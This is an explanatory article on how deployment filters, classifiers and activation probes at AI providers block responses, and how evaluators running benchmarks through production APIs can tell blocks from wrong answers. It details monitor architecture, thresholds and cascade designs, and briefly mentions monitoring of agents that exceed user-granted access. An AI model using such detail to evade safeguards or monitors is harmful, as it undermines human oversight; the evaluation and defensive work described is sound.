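# Deployment Filters and Classifiers in API-Based Tests of AI Capability

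## What an evaluator tests through a production API

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do in some area, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions or finding security holes in a program. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, defines an evaluation in its *Best Practice* (2026) as "a set of tasks presented to a model". When many evaluators use the same set of tasks with the same scoring, they usually call it a benchmark. It may hold thousands of multiple-choice questions, or a few dozen programming jobs that each take hours. The US standards agency NIST, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), describes automated benchmarks as common and particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. Some evaluators use them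 to compare products, others to judge whether a model could help someone mount a cyberattack.

Software called a harness sends each item to the model, runs any tools the model calls, and records what comes back. In its January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says the harness also supplies instructions and tools, grades the outputs and adds up the results. The guide calls each attempt at a task a trial. Evaluators often run several trials per task because a model's output varies from run to run.

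The harness also needs a way to reach the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough hardware can run those models directly. The developers of the most capable models mostly don't publish theirs, so an outside evaluator uses the production API, the commercial interface through which ordinary customers send requests. A program sends a request over the internet and gets back text, along with a few labelled fields about how the service handled it. The evaluator gets the same service as any customer, including the developer's filters. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page of its API documentation from late 2026, lists six Claude models with safety classifiers that can decline a request.

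### The path of one question

A biology benchmark might include a question about how a certain virus enters human cells, with four options, of which C is correct. The harness adds an instruction ("reply with one letter") and the name of the model being tested, then sends the request. The developer's input classifier, a separate AI system that looks for certain topics or intentions, checks the request before the model answers. If the classifier doesn't flag the request, the model starts writing. An output classifier checks the response during or after generation and can stop it. Whatever gets through goes back to the harness, where a scorer looks for a letter and compares it with the answer key. Real systems vary, and some filters also read the model's internal activity.

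The virus question can have four outcomes. The model may answer it or decline in its own words, which is a model refusal. A filter may withhold the response or cut it short, which is a block. A filter may also fire and have a second model, the fallback, answer instead.

The word "refusal" is confusing here. Anthropic's API attaches a "stop reason" to every successful response, and Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the stop reason "refusal" means a classifier intervened. When the model itself refuses, the customer receives ordinary text without that label. The table uses the values given in that document and in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*.

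| Result | What happened | What Anthropic's API returns | What a simple letter-matching scorer records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | No filter fired and the model answered | Text, normally with the stop reason "end_turn" | Right or wrong |
| Model refusal | No filter fired and the model declined | Ordinary text | Wrong |
| Block | A filter withheld the response or cut it short | The stop reason "refusal", with empty or partial text | Wrong |
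| Fallback answer | A filter fired and a second model answered | Text, with the second model's name in the response | Right or wrong, under the first model's name |

The last column describes a harness that reads only the response text. A harness that also reads the stop reason and the name of the model that answered can distinguish these cases.

In longer tasks, an agent (a model that uses tools in a loop) sends a new request after each tool result, and a filter can fire on any of these requests. ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5's filters fired in nearly every attempt, after an average of 27 turns, by which point a model may have done much of the work.

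### What the model can do and what the system delivers

People read a benchmark score as an estimate of either the model's capability or the deployed system's performance. Capability is how often the weights, given a sensible prompt, produce the right answer when nothing interferes. Performance is how often a person with a particular kind of account, using a particular interface, gets a right answer. Filters can create a large gap between these two rates, which are otherwise nearly equal.

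Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and the model alone would get 90 of them right. The filters block 30 questions, 27 of which the model would have answered correctly. An evaluator who records every block as a wrong answer reports a score of 63. If a fallback model instead answers the 30 blocked questions and gets 24 right, the score is 87.

The score of 63 is wrong as a measure of what the model can do. A filter reacts to a question's subject or apparent purpose, so a block is almost no evidence of whether the model knew the answer. The mistake is worst in a test of dangerous ability, because a low score looks reassuring and the filters most often block the questions that matter.

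A count of 63 correct answers may be exactly right as a measure of what the deployed system delivers. A customer who uses the API without a fallback gets 63 correct answers and no answer to 30 of the questions. Someone who uses an app that switches to the fallback automatically gets 87 correct answers. The evaluator therefore has to name the interface, the fallback setting and the type of account to fully specify "the deployed system".

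How evaluators handle blocked questions can change a score greatly. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, reported that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions when a fallback answered the blocked ones, and 55.56% when the testing company Vals AI counted them as failures. The article describes evaluators choosing between a "pure" test of the model and a "practical" test of what customers get. It also raises the objection that a pure score, taken without filters, describes a version the public can't use. That objection seems decisive for someone choosing which model to buy. It has much less force for someone assessing risk, because some people have access to the unfiltered model, and Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to its biological abilities, for instance by stealing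 the weights.

The International Network advises evaluators to document whether safeguards were on or off and to justify the choice by the purpose of the test. This is sound advice, but it assumes that evaluators have a choice, and outsiders who test through a production API often can't turn the filters off. If they meant to measure the model's ability, the most they can do is report that their access didn't suit that purpose.

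### One set of weights, two releases

Anthropic provided an unusually clean example on 9 June 2026, when it released the same model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and other subjects. Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. According to the system card, the two have the same underlying weights. Newer Claude models have followed, but the pair remains useful because Anthropic published test results for both.

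A model's name is a slightly rough guide to its filters. Anthropic's developer documentation describes Mythos 5 as the version without the safety classifiers, but its launch announcement says only that the safeguards are lifted "in some areas". The announcement also included a plan to give selected biology researchers the model with its biology and chemistry filters off and its cyber filters still on. An evaluator with special access therefore needs to know which filters the account is exempt from, which the model's name may not show.

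Anthropic chose which version to test for the system card "depending on context". It distinguishes the two quantities above, describing results from Mythos 5 as "reflecting the model's underlying capabilities" and results from Fable 5 as "matching the general access user experience".

Anthropic ran the cyber tests on Mythos 5 with safeguards off. It says it did so because the underlying model's ability matters most to its risk assessment, and because the result reflects what Mythos 5's cybersecurity users have. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 captured an average of 10.75 of 16 markers of progress, against 5.56 for Claude Opus 4.8, the older, weaker model that Fable 5 falls back to. Anthropic did not report cyber scores for Fable 5 in the card. Fable 5's filters fired so consistently on these tests that, with the fallback on, it performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. For the launch announcement,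 Anthropic also ran cyber evaluations with Fable 5 set to block requests instead of passing them to the fallback, and in that mode Fable 5 made no progress.

The same weights gave a record result, a middling one and a zero, and all three are accurate. The record result describes the model, and the other two describe what a customer gets with and without the fallback. Reporting one as if it were another causes confusion. Bloomberg headlined its report of the launch *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The article correctly explains that guardrails block the model from cyber tasks, but the headline implies that the model lacks the ability to do them.

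The system card's summary of general benchmarks has separate columns for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the Fable 5 scores include the effects of the filters and the fallback to Opus 4.8. Many rows have a figure in only one of these columns. Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, has a score only for Mythos 5, while FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, has one only for Fable 5. A reader who takes the best Claude score in each row is therefore mixing measurements of a model with measurements of a system that includes filters and a fallback model.

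The distinction hardly matters for much everyday work. Anthropic reported at launch that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in all other sessions. But that average covers all customer requests, while a virology or hacking benchmark consists almost entirely of the kind that tends to trigger the filters. An evaluator can therefore infer very little from the 5% figure about how many test items a filter will stop.

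A model without deployment filters can still refuse requests because of its training. Testing it is therefore different from testing a model with no restraints, and the difference is largest on the most dangerous subjects. For part of its chemical and biological testing, Anthropic used a helpful-only version, an earlier snapshot with the harmlessness safeguards removed. It ran its automated tests on novel biological weapons with the final Mythos 5, because refusals generally did not lower scores on those tests.

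### An early case: Gemini Pro in 2023

Evaluators ran into this problem well before Fable 5. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, December 2023) compared Google's Gemini Pro, then new, with two OpenAI models and the open-weight model Mixtral. The models are long obsolete, but the paper distinguishes unusually clearly between the filter's effect and the model's.

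One of the tests was MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Google's API had safety features that blocked some questions by default, but customers could turn them off. Akter and colleagues turned them off for their main results, then checked how many questions the API answered with them on. It still answered more than 95% of the questions in most subjects, but only 85% in "moral scenarios" and 28% in "human sexuality". If an evaluator had counted the missing answers as wrong, Gemini Pro could have scored at most 28% in human sexuality, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

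The scoring rule could also have raised scores. For one style of prompt, the team followed a common convention and had the scorer assume the answer "C" when it couldn't find one in the text, so an empty response counted as correct whenever the right answer was C.

In the translation tests, the ranking of the models depended on whether heavily blocked languages were counted. Akter and colleagues asked for translations from English into 20 languages, and in 12 of them the API blocked more than half of Gemini Pro's responses. They scored each translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. Across all 20 languages, Gemini Pro averaged 21.68 and OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Turbo averaged 40.00. Across the other eight languages, Gemini Pro scored slightly higher, with 53.31 to GPT 3.5 Turbo's 52.43.

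It isn't clear what blocked the other 12. The team reports that it disabled the safety settings for its analysis, so either a filter remained that customers couldn't control or the API rejected languages it didn't support. For Irish, Gemini Pro scored 0.00 and GPT 3.5 Turbo 46.72. The zero accurately reflected what a customer could get in Irish from Google's API that month, but it didn't measure how well the model itself could write the language.

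## How deployment filters decide to block a response

Several kinds of filter can cause a block like those in the 2023 Gemini tests, each acting at a different point between a customer's request and the finished answer. The table lists the main kinds. Models write their answers one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

| Filter | What it reads | What it outputs | When it can act |
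|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint | Any text a developer sends to it | Labels or scores for categories of harm | Whenever the developer calls it |
| Input classifier | The request | A score | Before the model starts to answer |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activity | A score at each token | While the model processes the request or writes the answer |
| Streaming output classifier | The answer so far | A score that changes as the answer grows | During the answer |
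| Exchange classifier | The request and the answer so far | A score that changes as the answer grows | Before and during the answer |
| Conversation or account monitor | Many messages, sometimes from separate conversations | A flag on the conversation or account | Once a pattern has built up, sometimes after the customer has the answer |

A moderation endpoint, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, is a separate service that labels text. An app developer sends it text, gets labels back, and writes the rule for what happens next. Developers can also run a labelling model on their own machines. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, two models with published weights that label content under a written policy they are given. An evaluator who sends items straight to a production API probably won't encounter a separate moderation endpoint, but one who tests another company's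 chatbot might.

Input classifiers act earliest, but they can only score the request because the model hasn't answered yet. Output classifiers score the answer itself. Many chat services show customers the text as the model generates it, so a filter that waited for the full answer would act too late. A streaming classifier instead rescores the text every few tokens and stops the answer when the score gets too high. An exchange classifier does the same but scores the answer together with the request, which helps because some answers seem harmless on their own.

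Activation probes don't read text at all. While a model processes a token it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which carry information about the subject. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations at one token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The function 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the score z into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the exchange is harmful. Since the model computes its activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Google's open-weight Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the 4-billion-parameter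 version as a separate classifier.

A probe that scores every token is hard to train because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with a harmless paragraph, and a probe that learned equally from every token would learn to score harmless openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues give most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most harmful, so it isn't penalised for scoring the opening as harmless. This weighting also heavily penalises confident false alarms, which suits a filter where one flag stops everything that follows. To keep one odd token from causing a block, they average the scores over 16 tokens in training and use a running average in operation.

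Some monitoring covers more than one exchange. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "safety context", a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations. OpenAI also trained the model so it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. In these cases the model refuses, rather than a filter blocking the response, but the user's flag comes from outside the conversation. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that run across many requests.

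Account-level monitoring could make the response to a benchmark question depend on the questions sent before it, although evaluators usually treat test items as independent. An account that has just sent 500 virology questions may look riskier than a new one, so the 501st question might get a different response than if it had been sent first.

### Scores and thresholds

Most of these filters produce a score, and the system blocks when the score exceeds a threshold the developer chooses. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In biology and security, harmful and harmless requests often get similar scores, so any threshold will miss some harmful requests or block some harmless ones.

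A simple calculation shows why a developer might choose a very low threshold. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the harm from missing a harmful request, and B the harm from blocking a harmless one. Blocking makes sense when p × M > (1 − p) × B, or equivalently when p > B / (B + M). If a miss does 999 times as much harm as a needless block, the threshold is one in a thousand, so the system should block even a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

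Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the filter blocks even though they are probably benign. Only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, and accepted that users would find the extra blocks frustrating.

The calculation assumes that a filter's score is a trustworthy probability, which it may not be. Developers can instead set the threshold from data. For most of their comparisons, Cunningham and colleagues chose the threshold at which a filter flagged 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset.

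That procedure fixes the block rate on ordinary chat as a whole, but not on any particular subject. Suppose 10,000 ordinary conversations include 30 about virology. A filter that blocks ten conversations, all of them about virology, meets the 0.1% target but blocks a third of the virology conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found a milder effect. With each filter set to a 0.1% rate on WildChat, their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate classifiers did.

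The trade-off between catching harmful requests and blocking harmless ones gets worse when harmful requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest, which would be very accurate by most standards. Out of ten million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so roughly 98% of its blocks would fall on harmless requests. An evaluator can therefore infer little from a block about whether a test item was dangerous.

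### Cheap screening before a closer look

A large language model can judge a request more carefully than a small classifier, but running one on every message is expensive. Developers therefore use a cascade, in which a filter that needs little compute screens every message and one that needs more judges only the messages the first filter flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work by Viola and Jones on object detection in images, where a layer that needed little compute quickly rejected most candidates.

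A flag from the screen only sends the exchange to a second, more compute-intensive filter for a closer check. The developer can therefore set the screen to flag generously, since the second filter will clear most of the false alarms. Misses are more serious, because the second filter never checks exchanges the screen doesn't flag.

In one version, Cunningham and colleagues used a screening model that was about a third of the size of the classifier behind it and needed about a third of the compute. The screening model passed about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier. If screening an exchange takes 1 unit of compute and the larger classifier takes 3, then 100 exchanges take 100 units for screening and 30 for the closer look, compared with 300 for running the larger classifier on everything. Screening accounts for 77% of the two-stage total, so the obvious way to save more is to use a lighter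 screen, such as a probe, which needs almost no extra compute.

OpenAI has used a cascade in which smaller, faster classifiers choose what its Safety Reasoner checks. The Safety Reasoner is an internal model that reasons through a written policy before labelling content. In some circumstances OpenAI runs this check asynchronously, so the user doesn't have to wait for the verdict and OpenAI can still intervene afterwards. An evaluator might then receive an answer that OpenAI's system later judges unsafe.

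The closer look also makes mistakes. In one test, OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and counted an input as correct only if the model matched the reference label for every policy. The Safety Reasoner got 52.2% right and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model 46.3%. This standard is strict, so errors on any single policy must be less common, but policy labels are clearly hard to get right even for a model that reasons about them.

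### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for two generations of one filter design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, paired an input classifier with an output classifier. The developers generate synthetic training examples from a "constitution", a set of rules about which content to allow or block. To cover a new subject or exempt a harmless one, they change the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

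Sharma and colleagues tested the filters on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The filters also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Both figures are now out of date, though people may still quote them to describe the drawbacks of this kind of protection.

Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the system in steps. They replaced the input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier, then put a smaller model in front of it as a screen, then replaced that screen with a probe. All four systems in the table target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The last column gives the number of serious weaknesses that hired testers found per 1,000 attempts. A weakness counted as serious if testers could use it to get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden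 questions.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, as rebuilt by Cunningham and colleagues | 100 | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 0.009 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 0.005 |

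The last row is the version that Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade. A probe monitors every exchange as Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects, writes its answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

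Anthropic ran this system on live traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a filter's verdicts don't affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for closer review, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, so the closer review cleared about 99% of what the probe escalated.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore has some cause other than the new design, perhaps different traffic or better training. The final system even refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The new design's clear gains are in cost and resistance to attack. If the older design still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the new one would add less than 1%, which removes one of the main reasons not to filter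 everything.

### Fable 5's cyber filter

The cyber filter on Claude Fable 5 follows the same pattern. According to Anthropic, a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates anything suspicious to a separate language model trained as a classifier, which considers the probe's output when deciding whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this classifier on exchanges that broke its cyber rules and variations of them, giving extra weight to long agentic tasks.

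Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after launch, because of US export controls. It brought the model back on 1 July with a retrained cyber classifier, which it said would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It then published a list of what the cyber filter should and shouldn't block. "Dual use" describes work that can help either attackers or defenders.

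| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, deploying ransomware, smuggling out stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, penetration testing, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
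| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying for a security certificate | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

This list shows why an evaluator and the developer may disagree about which blocks are mistakes. Building exploits, the task in ExploitBench, falls under high-risk dual use, and Fable 5's filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The testers meant no harm, but the filter worked as Anthropic designed it to, so these blocks weren't false positives. A block on a certification exam question would be one. A block on a request to find a simple flaw is harder to classify, because Anthropic would prefer to allow many such requests but deliberately blocks a large share of them.

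Fable 5 also launched with new classifiers for biology and chemistry, distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing one), and work that could speed up frontier AI development. Anthropic says the AI development filter narrowly targets work such as building pretraining pipelines, distributed training systems and specialised chips. A benchmark on machine-learning engineering could therefore trigger a filter even if it contains nothing about weapons or hacking.

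Fable 5's filters cover a much wider range of subjects than the weapons filter that Cunningham and colleagues measured. Anthropic's launch figure for blocking was under 5% of sessions for Fable 5, against 0.05% of queries for the earlier system. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many queries. But the architectures are nearly the same, so the wider range of subjects and the larger safety margin probably explain much of the gap. An evaluator who knows only that a system uses a probe and a classifier can infer very little about how often it will block.

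What a filter blocks can also change between model releases. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, kept the two-stage cyber filter but began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks the same searches in compiled programs, where the human-readable code is missing, because Anthropic considers them more typical of attackers. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 blocked harmless defensive coding significantly less often than Fable 5 did, but more often than Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. A security benchmark built from source code could therefore have a much lower block rate on Fable 5.1 than a benchmark that presents the same flaws in compiled form.

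### Similar filters at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's recent systems have many of the same parts. According to the security company NeuralTrust's account of the GPT-5.6 system card, classifiers monitor the model's activations as it writes. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check decides whether to block the answer or let it resume. If the answer passes, an evaluator may notice only a delay. A two-tier monitor also covers every conversation. A fast classifier flags cyber or biology content, and a safety reasoner then examines the flagged content.

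Screens differ in what they detect. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first tier in OpenAI's 2025 systems detected sensitive topics, whereas their own probe looked for attempts to bypass the safeguards. A topic screen will escalate nearly every item in a virology benchmark, so the block rate depends on the model that reviews the escalated items. Anthropic's cyber filter seems close to a topic screen, since Anthropic describes the Fable 5.1 probe as escalating anything "cyber related".

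For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. The monitor checks for misaligned behaviour by the model, such as exceeding the access a user gave it, which is different from checking the user's request. It covers every agent benchmark that an outsider runs through OpenAI's service, whatever the subject.

Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* covers activation probes like those Anthropic uses for screening. It cites several studies in which a probe screens first, followed by a language-model classifier. It also describes a cascade made only of probes, each using more compute than the last, which would avoid running a second language model.

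### Why harmless work gets blocked

A filter usually decides from only the text and the model's activity, and harmless and harmful work can look identical in both. A penetration tester and an attacker may ask for the same exploit. Anthropic says of high-risk dual use that the difference is who is doing the work and who authorised it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives examples from medicine: making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

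A developer can respond by blocking the whole subject, or by writing narrow rules and training the filter to recognise subtle differences, which takes time. Anthropic chose to block broadly for Fable 5's launch. In the system card, Anthropic says it put "robustness and coverage" first to release the model sooner, and would later work on precision, the share of blocked requests that the filter was meant to stop.

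In biology, the filter blocked almost every query. Anthropic says it chose this knowingly, because waiting for a narrower filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months and because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The decision worked well for customers who mainly write software, but anyone who tried to run a biology benchmark on Fable 5 in June would have received either a block or another model's answer on most items.

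To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution with detailed exemptions for benign uses, consulted internal and external experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. In Anthropic's tests, the update of 7 August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help with far more questions about symptoms, lab results and classroom biology. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which many tests of dangerous biological knowledge cover, still go to a weaker model.

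## Telling a blocked response from a wrong answer

An evaluator who runs a virology or hacking benchmark through a production API should expect some blocked responses, but the results file may not label them. Depending on the provider, a block can look like an empty answer, a sentence that stops halfway, a failed request or a slow one. Each of these can also have an ordinary cause, such as a token limit or an overloaded server.

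### What each provider returns

Web services attach a three-digit HTTP status code to every reply. A 200 means the request succeeded, a code in the 400s usually means something was wrong with the request, and a code in the 500s means the server failed. Some providers report blocks as errors and others report them as successes. The table compares the providers, using Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer documentation, Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, Microsoft's *Default safety policies* and AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*.

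| Service | How the block arrives | What to read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Successful response, HTTP 200 | Stop reason "refusal", plus a policy category that may be null |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Ordinary response | The same fields |
| Google's Gemini API, prompt blocked | Ordinary response | A "blockReason" such as "PROHIBITED_CONTENT" |
| Google's Gemini API, answer blocked | Ordinary response with the content cleared | A finish reason such as "SAFETY" |
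| OpenAI, content filter | Response marked incomplete | The reason "content_filter" |
| OpenAI, cyber safeguards | Error, sometimes in the middle of a stream | The error code "cyber_policy" |
| OpenAI, misalignment monitoring | HTTP 403, if the block comes before streaming | The error code "misalignment_policy_violation" |
| Azure OpenAI | Error | The category that triggered the filter |

Anthropic's example of a blocked response shows empty content, 412 input tokens and 0 output tokens. AWS's example, for the same model on Amazon's cloud, shows 1 output token and a differently worded explanation. A harness that looked for zero output tokens, or for a particular sentence, would detect only one of these blocks. Anthropic advises developers to check the stop reason instead, because the wording of the explanation changes and some genuine blocks have no category.

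If a blocked response comes with a category, the category can be surprising. Anthropic uses "cyber", "bio", "frontier_llm" (work on competing AI models), "general_harms" and "reasoning_extraction". The last applies when a prompt asks the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in the answer, such as in a scratchpad or a "reasoning" field of structured output. Many benchmark prompts ask for something like this, so an arithmetic benchmark could trigger a filter because of its answer format. Anthropic recommends changing the prompt in such cases because it has no recommended fallback model for that category.

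Anthropic's billing rules also give a rough clue about false positives. As of September 2026, it charges for "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" blocks even when the model wrote nothing, because it measures few false positives in those categories. It doesn't charge for "cyber" or "general_harms" blocks that come before any output. A "cyber" label is therefore probably weaker evidence that a request was harmful than those three labels, although Anthropic's figures presumably reflect customer traffic, not benchmarks.

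Google's codes separate more causes, but some remain vague. "RECITATION" means that a filter stopped the answer because it might repeat source material, rather than for safety reasons. "OTHER" covers everything without its own code, and Google Cloud notes beside it that the API doesn't support all languages. An evaluator who got "OTHER" on Irish translations today would still struggle to tell whether a filter or an unsupported language was the cause. The same uncertainty affected the 2023 Gemini tests.

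OpenAI's signals depend partly on which of its interfaces the harness uses. The GPT-6 Astra system card describes misalignment monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools, but the developer documentation describes narrower coverage. The monitor can stop a conversation in the Responses API if the harness uses persisted reasoning, WebSockets or OpenAI's compaction of long conversations. Without those features it only sends alerts, and it doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API. Two evaluators running the same agent benchmark on the same model could therefore face different filters. The error also has the type "invalid_request_error", so it looks like a formatting mistake in the harness.

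Microsoft says Azure's error names the category that triggered the filter, for both prompts and answers. But in the forum post *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a developer describes a research agent on Azure whose responses ended as incomplete because of a content filter, with no detail about the trigger, although the files it fetched seemed harmless. This is a single complaint, but it suggests that evaluators can't count on getting the category for long research tasks.

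### What error monitoring misses

Anthropic's blocked responses arrive with HTTP status 200, so the company warns that counting HTTP errors, which is how software teams usually watch for problems, will miss them. In its batch service, where a customer submits many requests at once, a blocked item has the result type "succeeded". In Managed Agents, its hosted agent service, a blocked turn can have the stop reason "end_turn", which usually indicates a normal finish. A harness therefore has to check a second field too, but Anthropic says that field can also be null on a blocked turn.

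It is also a mistake to treat every error as a technical fault and drop the item. Suppose two models each take a 100-question test, and each gets 64 questions right, 16 wrong and 20 blocked. One provider reports a block as a successful response with no text, and the other reports it as an error. A harness that marks empty answers wrong and drops errors would score the first model 64 out of 100 (64%) and the second 64 out of 80 (80%). The 16-point gap comes entirely from how the two providers report blocks.

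### How Inspect records a block

Harnesses can reduce this problem by translating the providers' signals into one value. Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), uses the stop reason "content_filter". UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect logs Anthropic's "refusal" as "content_filter" and stores the policy category and explanation with it.

By default, Inspect treats the block like any other model output. An agent stops unless the evaluator has turned on retries, and Inspect passes whatever output exists to the scorer. The scorer looks for a correct answer or a captured flag, finds none, and typically gives a zero that UK AISI calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". The log still contains the information needed to tell the two apart.

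The mapping is also recent for several providers. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) records these changes:

| Date in 2026 | Change in Inspect |
|---|---|
| 30 August | OpenAI's policy blocks that arrive mid-stream or as final errors become "content_filter" instead of failing the sample |
| 22 September | A new provider for Meta's Muse models reports blocked prompts as "content_filter" |
| 25 September | Some of Grok's safety refusals become "content_filter" instead of failing the sample |
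| 1 October | OpenAI's biology blocks become "content_filter" instead of failing the sample |

Before these changes to the harness, a blocked sample (one attempt at one test item) on OpenAI's or Grok's models could end in an error, which evaluators tend to notice. Now it gets a "content_filter" label and, usually, a score of zero. This is more consistent but easier to overlook, and upgrading the harness could change a benchmark score even if the model stays the same. Evaluators should report the harness version along with the score.

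A single label also loses some detail. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, keeps "guardrailIntervened", "contentFiltered" and "refusal" as separate stop reasons. An Inspect user who wants to know which layer stopped a response may need to check the provider's raw reply.

In September UK AISI added an option, fail_on_refusal, that makes blocks easy to notice again. When a response ends in "content_filter", Inspect raises an error that names the model, its role in the test and the policy category, and marks the attempt as failed. Inspect normally abandons a whole run at the first failed attempt, so an evaluator who wants to count blocks must set it to continue after errors. If the agent may retry up to N times, Inspect raises the error only after N + 1 consecutive blocks at one step. Some outside agent software that runs in the same process as Inspect catches all errors from its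 model calls, so this error is lost.

Recording a blocked attempt as an error keeps it from being counted as a wrong answer, but it also removes the item from the ordinary results. The evaluator still has to decide how to handle the missing result.

### Blocks in the middle of a task

The harness should log the turn at which each block occurred, because a filter can stop an agent late in a task, as Fable 5's filters did on ExploitBench. Whatever the model achieved before a block on turn 27 is a lower limit on what it could do, while a block on the first turn gives almost no evidence about its ability.

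If a filter cuts a response off after "Option B looks plausible, but", a scorer that searches for a letter may record B as the final answer. Anthropic advises developers to discard any partial text from a blocked response.

How a run continues after a block depends on the harness. Anthropic says the developer must reset the conversation by removing or rephrasing the turn that caused the block, and that continuing without a reset leads to more blocks. Some harnesses insert a prompt to continue after any turn without a tool call. Such a harness could collect one block after another until it reached its message limit, and someone skimming the log would think the agent had run out of time.

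OpenAI is stricter with its misalignment monitor. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution* says that nobody can resume a conversation once the monitor stops it. Biology filters can also end long jobs. In a forum complaint titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher describes leaving OpenAI's coding agent Codex on a research task overnight and finding that it had stopped with a notice that the content couldn't be displayed. The researcher got the same notice after asking for only the permitted part of the answer.

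Blocks are harder to find when an agent delegates work to subagents, which are further model calls with their own instructions. Anthropic notes that a single turn can produce several blocks this way. The main agent might receive nothing from a blocked subagent, continue without its result and give a poor answer. Its last response would still have a normal stop reason, so a harness needs to save the fields for every request in the task.

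### Blocks on the grading model

Many benchmarks use a second AI model to grade written answers. The grader receives the question, the answer and often a reference solution, so in a dangerous-knowledge benchmark its input contains at least as much sensitive text as the tested model's input did. If the grader runs behind a production API, the API provider's filters can block the grading request even though the original answer arrived intact.

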